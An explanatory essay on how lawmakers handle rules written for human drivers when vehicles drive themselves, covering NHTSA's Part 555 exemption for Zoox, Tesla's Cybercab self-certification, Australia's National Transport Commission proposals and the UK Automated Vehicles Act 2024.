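# Exempting autonomous systems from rules versus reassigning who must obey them

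## Why do rules written for people cause trouble for machines?

Most laws about driving, flying and giving financial advice were written for human drivers, pilots and advisers. Machines now do some of this work with nobody directing them from moment to moment, and the old rules fit them badly. Lawmakers' two main options are to exempt the machine from a rule, usually for a limited time, or to keep the rule and name a person or company that must make sure the machine obeys it. Governments have tried both on driverless cars, drones and financial technology. They now face the same choice over AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as buying, booking or running code.

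Suppose a driverless taxi has no steering wheel, no pedals and nobody in the front, and three ordinary rules apply: a car must have a brake pedal, its driver must hold a licence, and its driver must stop at red lights.

The pedal requirement is an equipment rule, a rule about what a product must contain or how its maker must build it. Under the American braking standard, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026), the service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". A car without pedals cannot meet that requirement, however well it stops. The maker could install a brake pedal that nobody is supposed to press, but a passenger might press it and interfere with the driving system, a hazard the law firm Crowell raises in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. The federal standards do not require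 an accelerator pedal, though, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*. The brake pedal rule clearly binds the manufacturer, but the manufacturer can't comply without spoiling the design.

A licensing rule allows only a qualified or authorised person to do a task. A driverless taxi has nobody to license. The passenger may have a licence, but she isn't driving and can't, and licensing laws have no procedure for issuing a licence to software. The rule's purpose, to ensure that whoever drives is competent, matters as much as ever.

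A conduct rule governs behaviour, such as stopping at a red light, keeping to the speed limit or not misleading a customer. A driverless taxi can obey the red-light rule, but the law lacks a duty-holder, the person or company that it requires to obey a rule and can penalise for a breach. If the taxi runs a red light, the police have no driver to fine.

Existing law contains many such rules. Australia's National Transport Commission, an independent body that advises the country's transport ministers, counted more than 700 provisions in transport law that could obstruct highly automated vehicles. It reported the figure in *Changing driving laws to support automated vehicles* (2017), a discussion paper that goes through driving law almost duty by duty. Some of the rules fit more than one category. For example, an Australian driver whose brake lights have failed must signal a stop by hand or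 with a mechanical device. This rule governs conduct, but following it depends on having either an arm or a piece of equipment.

### What lawmakers can do

An exemption, or waiver, is an official decision not to apply a rule to a named person or product, or not to enforce it against them, usually for a limited time and on conditions. American regulators have granted one to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, for vehicles without pedals. Reassignment is a law that keeps a duty in force but gives it to a different person or company. For example, running a red light is still an offence, but the company behind the driving system is responsible for it. Britain and several American states have passed such laws.

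Exemption and reassignment solve different problems. Reassigning the pedal rule would achieve nothing, because whoever took on the duty would be just as unable to comply. The taxi can stop at a red light, and everyone wants it to, so exempting it from that rule would be perverse.

Another response is to prohibit the system, which can happen without anyone deciding to do so. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Automated vehicles* explains that Australian law assumes a human driver and so does not allow automated vehicles on public roads outside trials. Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Tesla was touring its Cybercab, a taxi with no pedals or steering wheel, around its Australian showrooms but could not test it on public roads.

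Lawmakers can also rewrite the rule for everyone. In June 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, proposed to drop the requirement for hand- or foot-operated brakes in vehicles that no human will ever drive. According to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the required stopping distances would not change, whatever triggers the brakes. The brake warning light, which now has to be visible only from the driver's seat, would have to be visible from every seat in a vehicle without manual controls. The proposal would keep the rule's aims, that a car stops in time and that people know when it may not, without relying on a driver's foot or a driver's seat to achieve them.

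A rewritten rule covers any manufacturer that builds such a vehicle, with no application or expiry date. NHTSA has proposed similar changes to several other standards, including the one for the gear-position display (*Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, 2026). Once the updates are complete, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. That is some way off for brakes, where NHTSA extended the public comment period by 30 days. In the meantime, an exemption can cover a manufacturer until the new rule takes effect.

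The remaining option, seemingly the most direct, is to place the duty on the machine itself. This does not work at present, for reasons explained below.

### Obeying a rule and paying for harm

The taxi raises two legal questions that are easy to confuse. The first is who must obey the traffic rules and take the penalty for breaking them. The second is civil liability, which is about who must compensate someone who has been harmed. If the taxi runs a red light and hits nothing, it has broken a rule, but nobody has a claim. If it moves off correctly on green and a software fault sends it into a cyclist, the cyclist may have a large claim even though the taxi obeyed the red-light rule.

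A legislature can change who is liable for traffic offences without changing who pays for injuries, and vice versa. It could fine the driving-system company for every red light its vehicles run and still let injury claims go to the vehicle owner's insurer. Or it could make the company pay for all injuries but leave the traffic offences as they are, in which case the company would pay nothing when a taxi ran a red light without harming anyone. Similarly, waiving the pedal rule need not affect an injured passenger's right to sue.

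According to the National Transport Commission, Germany's 2017 amendments to its Road Traffic Act kept the driver and the owner liable for damage even while the car drove itself, though a driver who had used the automated mode lawfully might escape liability. The amendments did not address who was culpable for traffic offences committed in that mode. Existing Australian law leaves a comparable gap for car makers. They owe buyers guarantees under consumer law and may have to pay for safety defects, but driving law gives them no direct responsibility for how a car behaves on the road.

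Making a company responsible for a vehicle's compliance with driving rules can still leave a gap in injury insurance. The National Transport Commission's *Changing driving laws to support automated vehicles* (2018), the policy paper that followed its consultation, reports this objection from an industry group, the Australia and New Zealand Driverless Vehicle Initiative. The group said that many of Australia's compulsory injury-insurance schemes depend on negligent driving, and that a driving system cannot be negligent in the way a human can. If the group is right, a law could hold a company responsible whenever a driving system runs a red light, and some crash victims could still have to argue over whether their insurance scheme covers them. The Commission handled injury insurance in a separate project.

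### Why the machine cannot hold the duty

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. An ADS meets the tests Australian courts use to decide who is driving. Under the leading case, from the Supreme Court of Victoria, driving requires some control over the car's movement and direction and, generally, some part in its propulsion, and an ADS has all of these. But the model Australian Road Rules define a driver as "the person who is driving a vehicle". In law, "person" can include a company, but the National Transport Commission concluded that the term extends no further, and an ADS is "a system—not a person". A car driven by an ADS therefore has no driver under the model rules.

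One option is to amend the definition, as Tennessee did in 2017. Its statute lists an engaged automated driving system as a "person", alongside natural persons, firms and corporations, and treats it as the driver for determining liability under the traffic laws. In 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had told Google that the driver of a car that no occupant could drive was best understood as "whatever (as opposed to whoever)" was doing the driving.

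Wording of this kind makes it clear that the car may lawfully drive itself, but it is much less useful when something goes wrong. The penalties for breaking driving laws are fines, demerit points and, in serious cases, prison. An ADS has no money or licence to lose and cannot be punished with prison. A duty that rests on the system alone therefore binds nobody unless the law also names someone to pay the fine, and whoever is named then effectively holds the duty. The law could be different, and some writers have proposed giving AI agents legal duties of their own, but that option was not open to the Commission, which took it as settled that a human being or a corporation had to be held responsible.

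The Commission considered several candidates for who should be responsible for the driving. In cars that sometimes hand control back, the human who must be ready to take over is present, but it seemed unfair to punish them for the car's mistakes while the car was designed to let them stop watching the road. Whoever starts the vehicle or registered it can keep the sensors clean and the software current, but may be miles away and have done nothing wrong. The manufacturer has money and control, but may not be the firm that vouched for the automated driving system (ADS). The Commission settled on whichever company certifies to the government that the ADS can drive safely and lawfully, and called it the automated driving system entity. This company is an example of a responsible entity, the general term for a company that has the legal duties for what an autonomous system does.

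The Commission added that the company should be responsible only for what it can control. That covers steering, speed, signals and giving way, but not every duty the law has given drivers over the years simply because they were present.

Some of a driver's duties after a crash are hard for a driverless taxi to carry out. An Australian driver must stop at the scene and give their details to any other driver involved and, in some circumstances, to the police. In Victoria, a driver must report in person to a police station if someone is injured and no officer attends. The taxi can stop, but it may not be able to tell which of the people standing in the road is the other driver, and it cannot report in person to a police station. Some American states treat the duty as met if the vehicle stays at the scene and its owner or operator contacts the police. The Australian paper suggested giving the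 task to an occupant who had been able to stop the vehicle or, if nobody was aboard, solving the problem through the car's design.

Other duties are just as hard for a machine to meet. The driver of a heavy vehicle who stops on the road must in some circumstances set out warning triangles. A person must obey a police officer's reasonable traffic directions, but an ADS is not a person and may not be able to recognise an officer or judge what is reasonable. The Commission conceded that if something falls off an empty driverless vehicle, there may be no one who can pick it up.

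The Commission considered these duties one at a time and treated them differently. Some needed only new wording, such as replacing "as near as practicable" with a figure in metres or seconds that an engineer can program. It wanted to disapply the rule that a driver must have "proper control", which police take to mean sitting in the driver's seat with a hand on the wheel, because that rule deals with human inattention. For a third group, it proposed exempting the machine and giving the duty to somebody else, such as making a parent or accompanying adult responsible for a child's seatbelt. ("Exempt" in the Commission's papers means a permanent exception in the statute, which is closer to rewriting the rule than to an exemption as defined above.) A single reform can thus relieve the machine of a duty and assign that duty to a person.

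### The case for each strategy

Exemptions are quick, at least where a statute already lets an official grant them. They are reversible, because the official can attach conditions and let the permission lapse. They also produce evidence, since cars on real roads meet situations that nobody drafting a bill would have thought of. The National Transport Commission supports continued trials, arguing that they help firms refine the technology and help the public understand it.

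Australia's timetable is probably the best argument for exemptions. In May 2018 ministers agreed to a new national law that would always make some legal entity responsible for an ADS, and ECD Online's *Coming soon* reported that it would be in place by 2020. In November 2025 ministers agreed to allow automated vehicles on conditions, in selected places, from 2027. Tesla, which has an obvious interest, expects the law in 2029 and has asked for trial permits in the meantime. Some of the delay comes from coordinating state, territory and national law, so a country with one parliament might move faster. Still, a government that allows no automated vehicles on the road until it has reassigned every duty may wait a long time.

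The argument for reassignment is that people still need the protection the rules provide. A pedestrian on a crossing needs cars to stop at a red light whether a person or a machine is driving. Reassignment keeps the rule and makes someone responsible if it is broken. In 2018, the Commission's Paul Retter told ECD Online that without new law there would be "no-one to hold responsible" for obeying the road rules when an ADS is in control. Insurers and police said much the same in the consultation. Companies would also benefit, because manufacturers have a reason to stay out of the market if they can't tell what they will be held responsible for.

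But naming a company as the responsible party does not guarantee that it will take much notice. The National Transport Commission acknowledged that, under its own preferred option, an ordinary traffic fine might be too small to make a corporation change its software, and that enforcement agencies, knowing this, might not bother to pursue one.

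## What does a safety exemption for a driverless car waive, and what does it leave untouched?

An American safety exemption lets a manufacturer build and operate a vehicle that does not meet certain equipment rules. Traffic law still applies to the vehicle, and the exemption does not settle who is responsible for violations.

In the United States, NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, equipment rules covering such things as brakes, lamps, mirrors, glass and crash protection. A manufacturer generally may not sell a vehicle, or put it into interstate commerce, unless it meets every standard that applies to it. NHTSA does not approve new models. As Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply, and the agency can investigate if it has doubts.

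Under self-certification, the manufacturer initially decides which standards apply. A company building a driverless car might reason that the windscreen wiper standard doesn't apply because wipers exist for the driver. If NHTSA agrees, the company needs no exemption, but if it disagrees, the company had no right to put the car on the market without one.

A robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel and pedals does not need the exemption. Waymo and Zoox cars can both carry passengers with nobody driving, but Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* points out that Zoox needed a federal approval that the current fleet of Waymo, its larger rival, does not.

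### How a Part 555 exemption works

Exemptions for commercial use are called Part 555 exemptions, after their section of the federal regulations. According to NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, the manufacturer must identify the exact requirements it wants waived, explain how its vehicle differs from one that meets them, and argue that an exemption would serve the public interest. NHTSA announces the application in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and puts the documents in a public file, except what the applicant has asked it to keep confidential. After a public comment period, it publishes its decision with reasons. An applicant that is denied can try again with new evidence.

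A manufacturer can seek an exemption on four grounds. If it made fewer than 10,000 vehicles in the previous year, it can claim substantial economic hardship, as long as it has tried in good faith to comply. Any manufacturer can seek an exemption to develop or test a new safety feature, if the feature is at least as safe as the standard it departs from. It can also seek one to develop or test a low-emission vehicle, if the exemption would not unreasonably reduce the vehicle's safety. Finally, it can argue that compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as one that complies. In every case, NHTSA must also find that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the aims of the safety statute.

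Zoox sought its exemption on the ground of overall safety. This requires the applicant to report any tests in which its vehicle fell short of a standard, show by how much, and describe any safety features it has added that the standards do not require. The vehicle can do worse than a conventional car in one area if it makes up for this by doing better in another. The applicant must also show that complying with the standards would stop it from selling the vehicle. Zoox intends to keep its robotaxis and sell rides, but NHTSA interprets "sale" to include commercial operation.

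Except in hardship cases, a manufacturer may sell no more than 2,500 exempted vehicles in any 12-month period. NHTSA interprets this cap to cover vehicles the manufacturer operates commercially as well as those it sells.

Exemptions last up to two years, or three in cases of hardship, but only the permission to manufacture expires. A robotaxi built on the last day can stay in service for the rest of its working life, still subject to the exemption's conditions. If the company properly applies for renewal at least 60 days before the deadline, the old exemption continues until NHTSA decides. NHTSA can end an exemption early if it no longer serves the public interest or if the applicant obtained it with false or misleading information. Any interested person can petition the agency to do so.

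### Exemptions for demonstrations

NHTSA runs a separate programme that can exempt automated vehicles not yet in commercial service for research, demonstrations, training and a few other purposes. The agency gives its decision in a letter to the applicant, without the public notices that Part 555 requires. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the programme covered more than 460 imported vehicles in over 130 American cities from 2016 through 2025. Only imported vehicles were eligible until April 2025, when NHTSA opened the programme to American-built vehicles, having recognised that it was giving companies that built abroad more room to experiment than those that built at home.

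The permission is much narrower than a Part 555 exemption. NHTSA's letter to Zoox, the first American manufacturer to benefit, covers only the individual vehicles listed in an appendix. Zoox must ask again before it puts another car on the road, even one of the same model. It may not sell the vehicles without NHTSA's authorisation or charge for rides in them.

### How Zoox got its exemption

In 2022 Zoox certified, without first asking for permission, that its robotaxi met all the applicable standards. NHTSA opened an investigation, inspected two of the vehicles and, in December 2024, sent Zoox a report listing what NHTSA called "multiple apparent noncompliances".

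Zoox and NHTSA disagreed about how to read the standards. In a 2025 letter to NHTSA, Zoox said it had certified the vehicles in good faith "under a reasonable and logical reading" of the rules. It acknowledged the agency's position that even a vehicle driven only by software must have certain hand and foot controls, and aids to a human driver's vision such as wipers and mirrors.

In June 2025 Zoox applied for a demonstration exemption. NHTSA granted it on 4 August and closed the investigation. The exemption covered every purpose-built Zoox vehicle then operating on American public roads. NHTSA announced that Zoox had to remove or cover all statements that the vehicles met federal standards. Zoox did not have to concede that its reading of the standards was wrong, but it could no longer rely on that reading to put cars on the road.

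Since the demonstration exemption did not allow fares, Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption on 22 August. NHTSA announced the application in September, in *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025), and asked Zoox for more information about the vehicle's design, driving system and operations. It invited public comment in March 2026 and granted the exemption on 30 July. Law firm Baker Donelson's analysis, *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, describes it as the first Part 555 exemption for a passenger vehicle with an automated driving system and no manual controls. Zoox may build up to 2,500 vehicles a year until 31 July 2028, but it may not sell them to the public.

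The application took a little over eleven months, which is slow, though faster than passing legislation. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors has since shut down, never received the exemption it sought for its Origin shuttle, according to InsideEVs. NHTSA has conceded that its traditional process was "inadequate" for deciding these applications in good time.

### The eight standards

In its notice of the grant, NHTSA (2026) exempted the Zoox from parts of eight standards. The agency has proposed or announced changes to seven of them, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

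| Standard | Subject | NHTSA's plans to rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging | Proposed, March 2026 |
| 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing | Proposed, March 2026 |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Announced |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Announced |
| 135 | Brakes | Proposed, June 2026 |
| 201 | Protection of occupants who strike the interior | Announced, for sun visors and warning labels |
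| 205 | Window glass | Not on the announced list |
| 208 | Protection of occupants in a crash | Announced, for sun visors and warning labels |

According to its application, Zoox designed its vehicle never to have a human driver, so the vehicle lacks the foot control that the brake standard requires. The driving system applies the brakes instead, so the useful evidence is how well that system stops the vehicle. NHTSA invites makers of automated vehicles to describe any backup braking system, the hardest braking the driving system can apply, and the vehicle's shortest stopping distance from top speed. The agency can then compare those figures with the standard's requirements for an ordinary car.

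Wipers are a less straightforward case. The windscreen standards protect a driver's view of the road, but a Zoox uses sensors instead. No other device on the windscreen could serve the same purpose, so the useful evidence is how well the sensors work in rain, snow or fog. NHTSA asks applicants about the sensors' limits and the weather that may affect them. The conditions of the Zoox exemption also forbid the vehicles to operate in adverse weather, a restriction that no equipment standard places on an ordinary car.

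NHTSA exempted Zoox from only certain requirements within each of the eight standards. This includes standards 201 and 208, whose titles refer to protecting passengers in a crash. NHTSA's planned changes to both concern sun visors and warning labels, so the waived requirements are probably of that kind. Zoox must still meet the rest of the eight standards and every other standard that applies to the vehicle.

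### The conditions

NHTSA used to attach conditions to exemptions only occasionally, and it fixed them for the life of the vehicle. Fixed conditions don't suit a driving system well, because its abilities change with each software update. The Zoox grant therefore includes a permanent condition of continuing oversight, and NHTSA puts the details in separate documents called Operational Authorizations. The manufacturer can start work under an initial authorization and ask for a new one to operate in another place or add a capability. NHTSA publishes each authorization and can change its terms without reopening the exemption.

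Baker Donelson summarises the conditions for Zoox. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and children under eight may not ride alone. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases. Each month it must report events such as lane departures, disengagements of the driving system, and citations for moving violations. After an incident it must supply crash data, video and police reports within set periods. NHTSA can suspend or revoke the authorisation, and Zoox must be able to stop the whole fleet if the agency identifies an imminent danger. Carrier Management (2026) adds that the remote operators must all be in the United States, and that Zoox must report inappropriate stops on the road.

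Most of these conditions concern how the vehicle drives and how the company supervises it, rather than equipment such as pedals or wipers. NHTSA has said it wants the reports partly as data for a future national standard.

NHTSA collects some information from companies that have no exemption. Under a standing order, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and NHTSA received reports of 517 such crashes between June and the end of 2025. But the order mainly covers crashes. The monthly reports, the rule about children and the power to stop the fleet come with the Zoox exemption, and a company can avoid them if its robotaxis have steering wheels, even unused ones.

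### Who answers for the driving

No federal safety standard yet covers how well an automated driving system drives. NHTSA announced in March 2026 that it was starting work on performance requirements, which it calls the first of their kind. Progress may be slow, because a federal standard must be objective and practicable and include a test that manufacturers can use to check that their vehicles comply. Such a test is easier to design for stopping distance than for judging whether a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data and speed up the work.

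In June 2026 the United States voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving. The draft required a safety case, meaning a documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after vehicles enter service. The vote did not create a federal standard that NHTSA could apply to Zoox.

This gap affects how much an exemption can establish. NHTSA compares the robotaxi with a vehicle that meets the existing standards, which a car can do however badly it is driven. The application instructions reflect this focus on the vehicle. NHTSA requires evidence about the vehicle's departures from the standards but only "suggests" that the manufacturer submit information about the driving system. The suggested information includes how the company identifies the traffic laws that apply, how it monitors compliance, and in what conditions the system may break those laws. An applicant that left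 this out might well fail the public-interest test, but NHTSA has no federal driving standard against which to judge even complete answers.

Federal regulators approach exemptions for human drivers rather differently. The issue of the Federal Register (2026) that invited comments on Zoox also contains the trucking regulator's decision to renew exemptions for twelve commercial drivers who do not meet the hearing standard for their job. The regulator first checked each driver's record for crashes and moving violations, which it treats as a guide to how someone will drive in future. NHTSA only suggests that a robotaxi maker include its test history and past incidents in its application.

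State law determines who is responsible for the driving. The federal exemption does not excuse a Zoox that runs a red light, and the waived standards don't determine whom the police should cite. Zoox's duty to report citations makes sense only if states can still issue them, and Texas and California have their own rules about traffic violations by driverless cars. The exemption also does not entitle Zoox to charge for rides everywhere. InsideEVs reports that in California the company would also need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission.

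Exempted vehicles are also still subject to recall. Shortly before the grant, Zoox recalled its software over how the vehicles drove in heavy smoke. None of the eight waived standards would have caught this driving problem.

### The case against the exemption

Transport unions wanted Zoox to meet the same standards as everyone else. On the last day for comments, the Transportation Trades Department, part of the AFL-CIO union federation, sent NHTSA a letter titled *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, supported the application. It has long argued for performance-based standards and for exemptions from outdated rules.

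One reason for caution is that the evidence of equal safety comes largely from the applicant, and the public can't see all of it. Zoox sought confidential treatment for parts of its application, its appendices and its answers to NHTSA's questions, so the agency released redacted versions, and anyone challenging the safety comparison had to work without the full evidence. This is a better reason for caution than equal treatment, which isn't decisive on its own because Congress expressly allowed exemptions for vehicles that are just as safe.

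NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, defended the decision in an interview quoted by Carrier Management. He said that the Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle", but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately" and could withdraw the exemption if major safety problems emerged. His answer is reasonable for the equipment, which NHTSA could compare with existing standards. For the driving, it amounts to a promise to keep monitoring the vehicles. That may be the best NHTSA can do without a driving standard, but the public shares the road with the vehicles while the agency monitors them.

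### Making exemptions unnecessary

NHTSA is making exemptions easier to get while it works to remove the need for them. The day after the Zoox grant, it published an interim rule that lets the administrator include vehicles manufactured before an exemption takes effect. Previously, an exemption could cover only vehicles manufactured on or after that date. A company can now build first and apply later, at its own risk. NHTSA later gave the public another 30 days to comment, at the request of a car industry association. The agency is also considering an application from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board.

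The proposed changes to the standards go well beyond the brake pedal and gear display. Vehicles without manual controls would no longer have to meet either of the two windscreen standards. Manufacturers must currently fix the tyre information placard to the driver's side. In a vehicle with no driver's side, the placard would go on the left.

NHTSA's detailed oversight of Zoox depends on the exemption. Once NHTSA rewrites the ordinary standards so that a robotaxi without pedals can meet them, it will have no exemption to which it can attach conditions. It would still receive crash reports and oversee recalls, but it would lose the monthly data and the limits on where and when the vehicles operate unless it had put something else in place. It would be sensible to finish the driving standard before the equipment rules, which are currently further along.

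### Tesla's alternative

Tesla has tried to do without an exemption. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which it had certified as meeting all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the Cybercab lacks "permanently attached, conventional manual controls", including a brake pedal, steering wheel and mirrors. The agency wants to know how far Tesla's certification depended on deciding that some standards do not apply to such a car.

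Zoox had tried self-certification four years before Tesla, and NHTSA had disagreed with its reading of the rules. Stan (2026) notes in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* that Zoox had since petitioned for an exemption and obtained it. Tesla may have a better argument, but it has not made it in public. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions, and Rivers (2026) reported in November, in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, that the public version of Tesla's answers contained no information.

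If NHTSA accepts the certification, Tesla can build Cybercabs without an annual cap or any of the conditions that apply to Zoox. If NHTSA rejects it, Tesla could still apply for an exemption, which would limit it to 2,500 vehicles a year. The interim rule would allow the agency to include cars that Tesla has already built in that exemption.

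## How can a driver's duties be moved to a company?

If the law does not move a driver's duties, they stay with whoever is sitting at the controls. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had turned off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

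In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, but the settlement covered only civil liability.

It was fair to hold Vasquez partly responsible, since watching the road was her job. But the company had written the software and disabled the brakes, and the ordinary rules of driving applied to her, not to the company. A legislature that wants a different result has to give the company a duty and decide how much of the human's duty to remove.

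### Britain's test for self-driving

Britain has tried to do both in one statute, the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024). The Act largely follows the recommendations in *Automated Vehicles: joint report* (2022), by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which are official law-reform bodies.

The Act first defines when a car counts as driving itself. To pass the self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. It travels autonomously if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". "Legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, so a car can pass even if it might occasionally break a rule. The result can vary by place and conditions, so a car might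 pass on motorways but fail in town.

Uber's car would not have passed the British Act's test, because Vasquez was there to monitor it and intervene. She would therefore have remained the driver, with all of a driver's duties. The Act protects people who use systems the government has authorised, but does little for the people companies employ to test unfinished ones.

The Law Commissions consulted on three possible standards of safety: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and safer than the average driver. The third is less demanding than it sounds, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The Commissions left the choice to ministers, but Parliament then set a minimum in the Act, which requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for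 at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". Both Houses of Parliament must approve the principles before the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, can authorise any vehicle. American federal law has no equivalent, as the Zoox exemption showed.

### The companies that take over

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity at all times. This is the Act's main responsible entity, and its general duty is to make sure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. It must be of good repute, in good financial standing and competent. The Law Commissions expected it to be the manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture between them. A public register lists the entity for each authorisation, so nobody has to work out after an incident which of several suppliers was in charge of the driving.

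Vehicles that travel with nobody aboard who could drive also need a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The operator can be the self-driving entity or a separate firm. The Law Commissions wanted the requirement to cover privately owned vehicles as well as taxi fleets, since a family car can break down on a motorway with only children inside.

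Using such a vehicle without licensed oversight is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, or by life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone. In effect, the Act replaces the driving licence, which a passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't need, with an operator's licence for the company overseeing the journey.

The Law Commissions considered whether to regulate the organisation or the individuals working in its control room, and the Act licenses the organisation. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving instead requires a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person able to deactivate the vehicle remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor need not watch the vehicle constantly. Assigning these duties to a particular person makes it clear who should act in an emergency, but it also brings back some of the risk that Vasquez faced, of an individual taking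 the blame for a system that somebody else designed.

### The person in the driver's seat

Other authorised cars will drive themselves for part of a journey, and a human will drive the rest. Under the Act, this human is the "user-in-charge" while the system is driving. The user-in-charge must be in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but not controlling it.

Section 47 of the Act gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences arising from the way the vehicle is driven, including its use of signals and lights. They commit no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The immunity can continue after the car hands back control. If the car does so a moment before a collision that no driver could avoid, the user-in-charge is still immune unless their own driving after taking over fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

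Section 48 limits this immunity. The car may issue a transition demand, which is a request to take over within a set period. The immunity ends when that period does, even if the user-in-charge has slept through the alarm. The car must still deal safely with getting no response, and if its failure to do so results in an offence, the immunity continues.

The immunity also does not cover someone who gets out and leaves the car illegally parked, or whose car enters a toll road or charging zone without payment. It does not cover anyone who tampers with the equipment so that the system will drive where it is not authorised to.

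For every other purpose the user-in-charge is legally the driver, and must have a licence and be fit to drive. The Law Commissions separated the driving itself from drivers' other legal duties. They left the human responsible for insurance, roadworthiness, loading, children's seatbelts and the duties that follow an accident. This largely avoids the difficulty Australia's National Transport Commission had with such duties, because someone is present who can carry them out. The Act also makes it an offence to use an automated vehicle in an obviously dangerous state.

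The Law Commissions had to decide whether a user-in-charge should react to anything other than a transition demand. Some in the industry thought the person should respond to an evident failure such as a burst tyre. German law required a response to obvious circumstances, and France and Australia had considered responses to emergency vehicles in particular. The Commissions rejected all of these because they thought it unrealistic to expect people to deal with events on a road they had been told they need not watch. Someone playing loud music, for example, may not hear a siren. The car therefore has to detect the siren itself, or detect that it can't cope and give enough warning.

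The immunity in effect permanently exempts the human, and the Act pairs it with a reassignment. When the system is driving, a vehicle "commits a traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, had an individual been in control. The self-driving entity can then face sanctions. Parliament therefore does not have to rewrite each traffic rule, because all driving law carries over, including rules passed later.

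The company's liability does not exactly match the driver's immunity. In deciding whether there has been an infraction, the regulator must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind, so offences that depend on knowledge or intent do not count. The human's immunity is also automatic, whereas the Secretary of State "may" act on an infraction but does not have to. If the department lacks the staff or the will to act, nobody enforces the duty against the company, even though the driver no longer has it.

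### Sanctions, and companies that disappear

After an infraction, the Secretary of State can issue a compliance notice, which sets out what the self-driving entity must do to make similar infractions less likely. A redress notice can require it to make up for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to other road users. The Secretary of State can also impose a monetary penalty. Regulations will set the maximum and may tie it to the company's turnover, which would address the Australian concern that an ordinary traffic fine would barely affect a corporation. If the fault lies wholly with the licensed operator's failure to meet its own requirements, the operator faces these sanctions instead of the self-driving entity.

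The Secretary of State can also suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, even for a single infraction. The company normally gets a chance to respond first, but in an urgent case the Secretary of State can suspend the authorisation before hearing the company's objections. In either case, the company can appeal to a tribunal.

All of these are civil sanctions. The Law Commissions wanted regulators to learn from mistakes, as they do in aviation, rather than look for somebody to convict. That makes sense for software because correcting a fault changes every car that runs the same program, while prosecuting a human driver may change how one person drives.

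The Act treats dishonesty and concealment more severely. A company that gives the regulator false safety information, or withholds what it must provide, commits a crime. Senior managers who consent to this also commit a crime, and the person the company nominated as responsible for the information can too. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or fourteen if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident that the information would have warned of. An executive who hid a known weakness in detecting pedestrians could therefore go to prison, but the Act creates no offence of designing a driving system badly and being honest about it. Britain's general law on corporate manslaughter still applies.

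A company cannot carry out its duties once it has closed. General Motors shut down Cruise, and other developers may fail while their cars are still on the road. Under Schedule 1, the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation without the usual procedure if the vehicle no longer has a self-driving entity, or if the regulator can no longer serve notices on the one it has. The decision can take effect as soon as the department publishes it.

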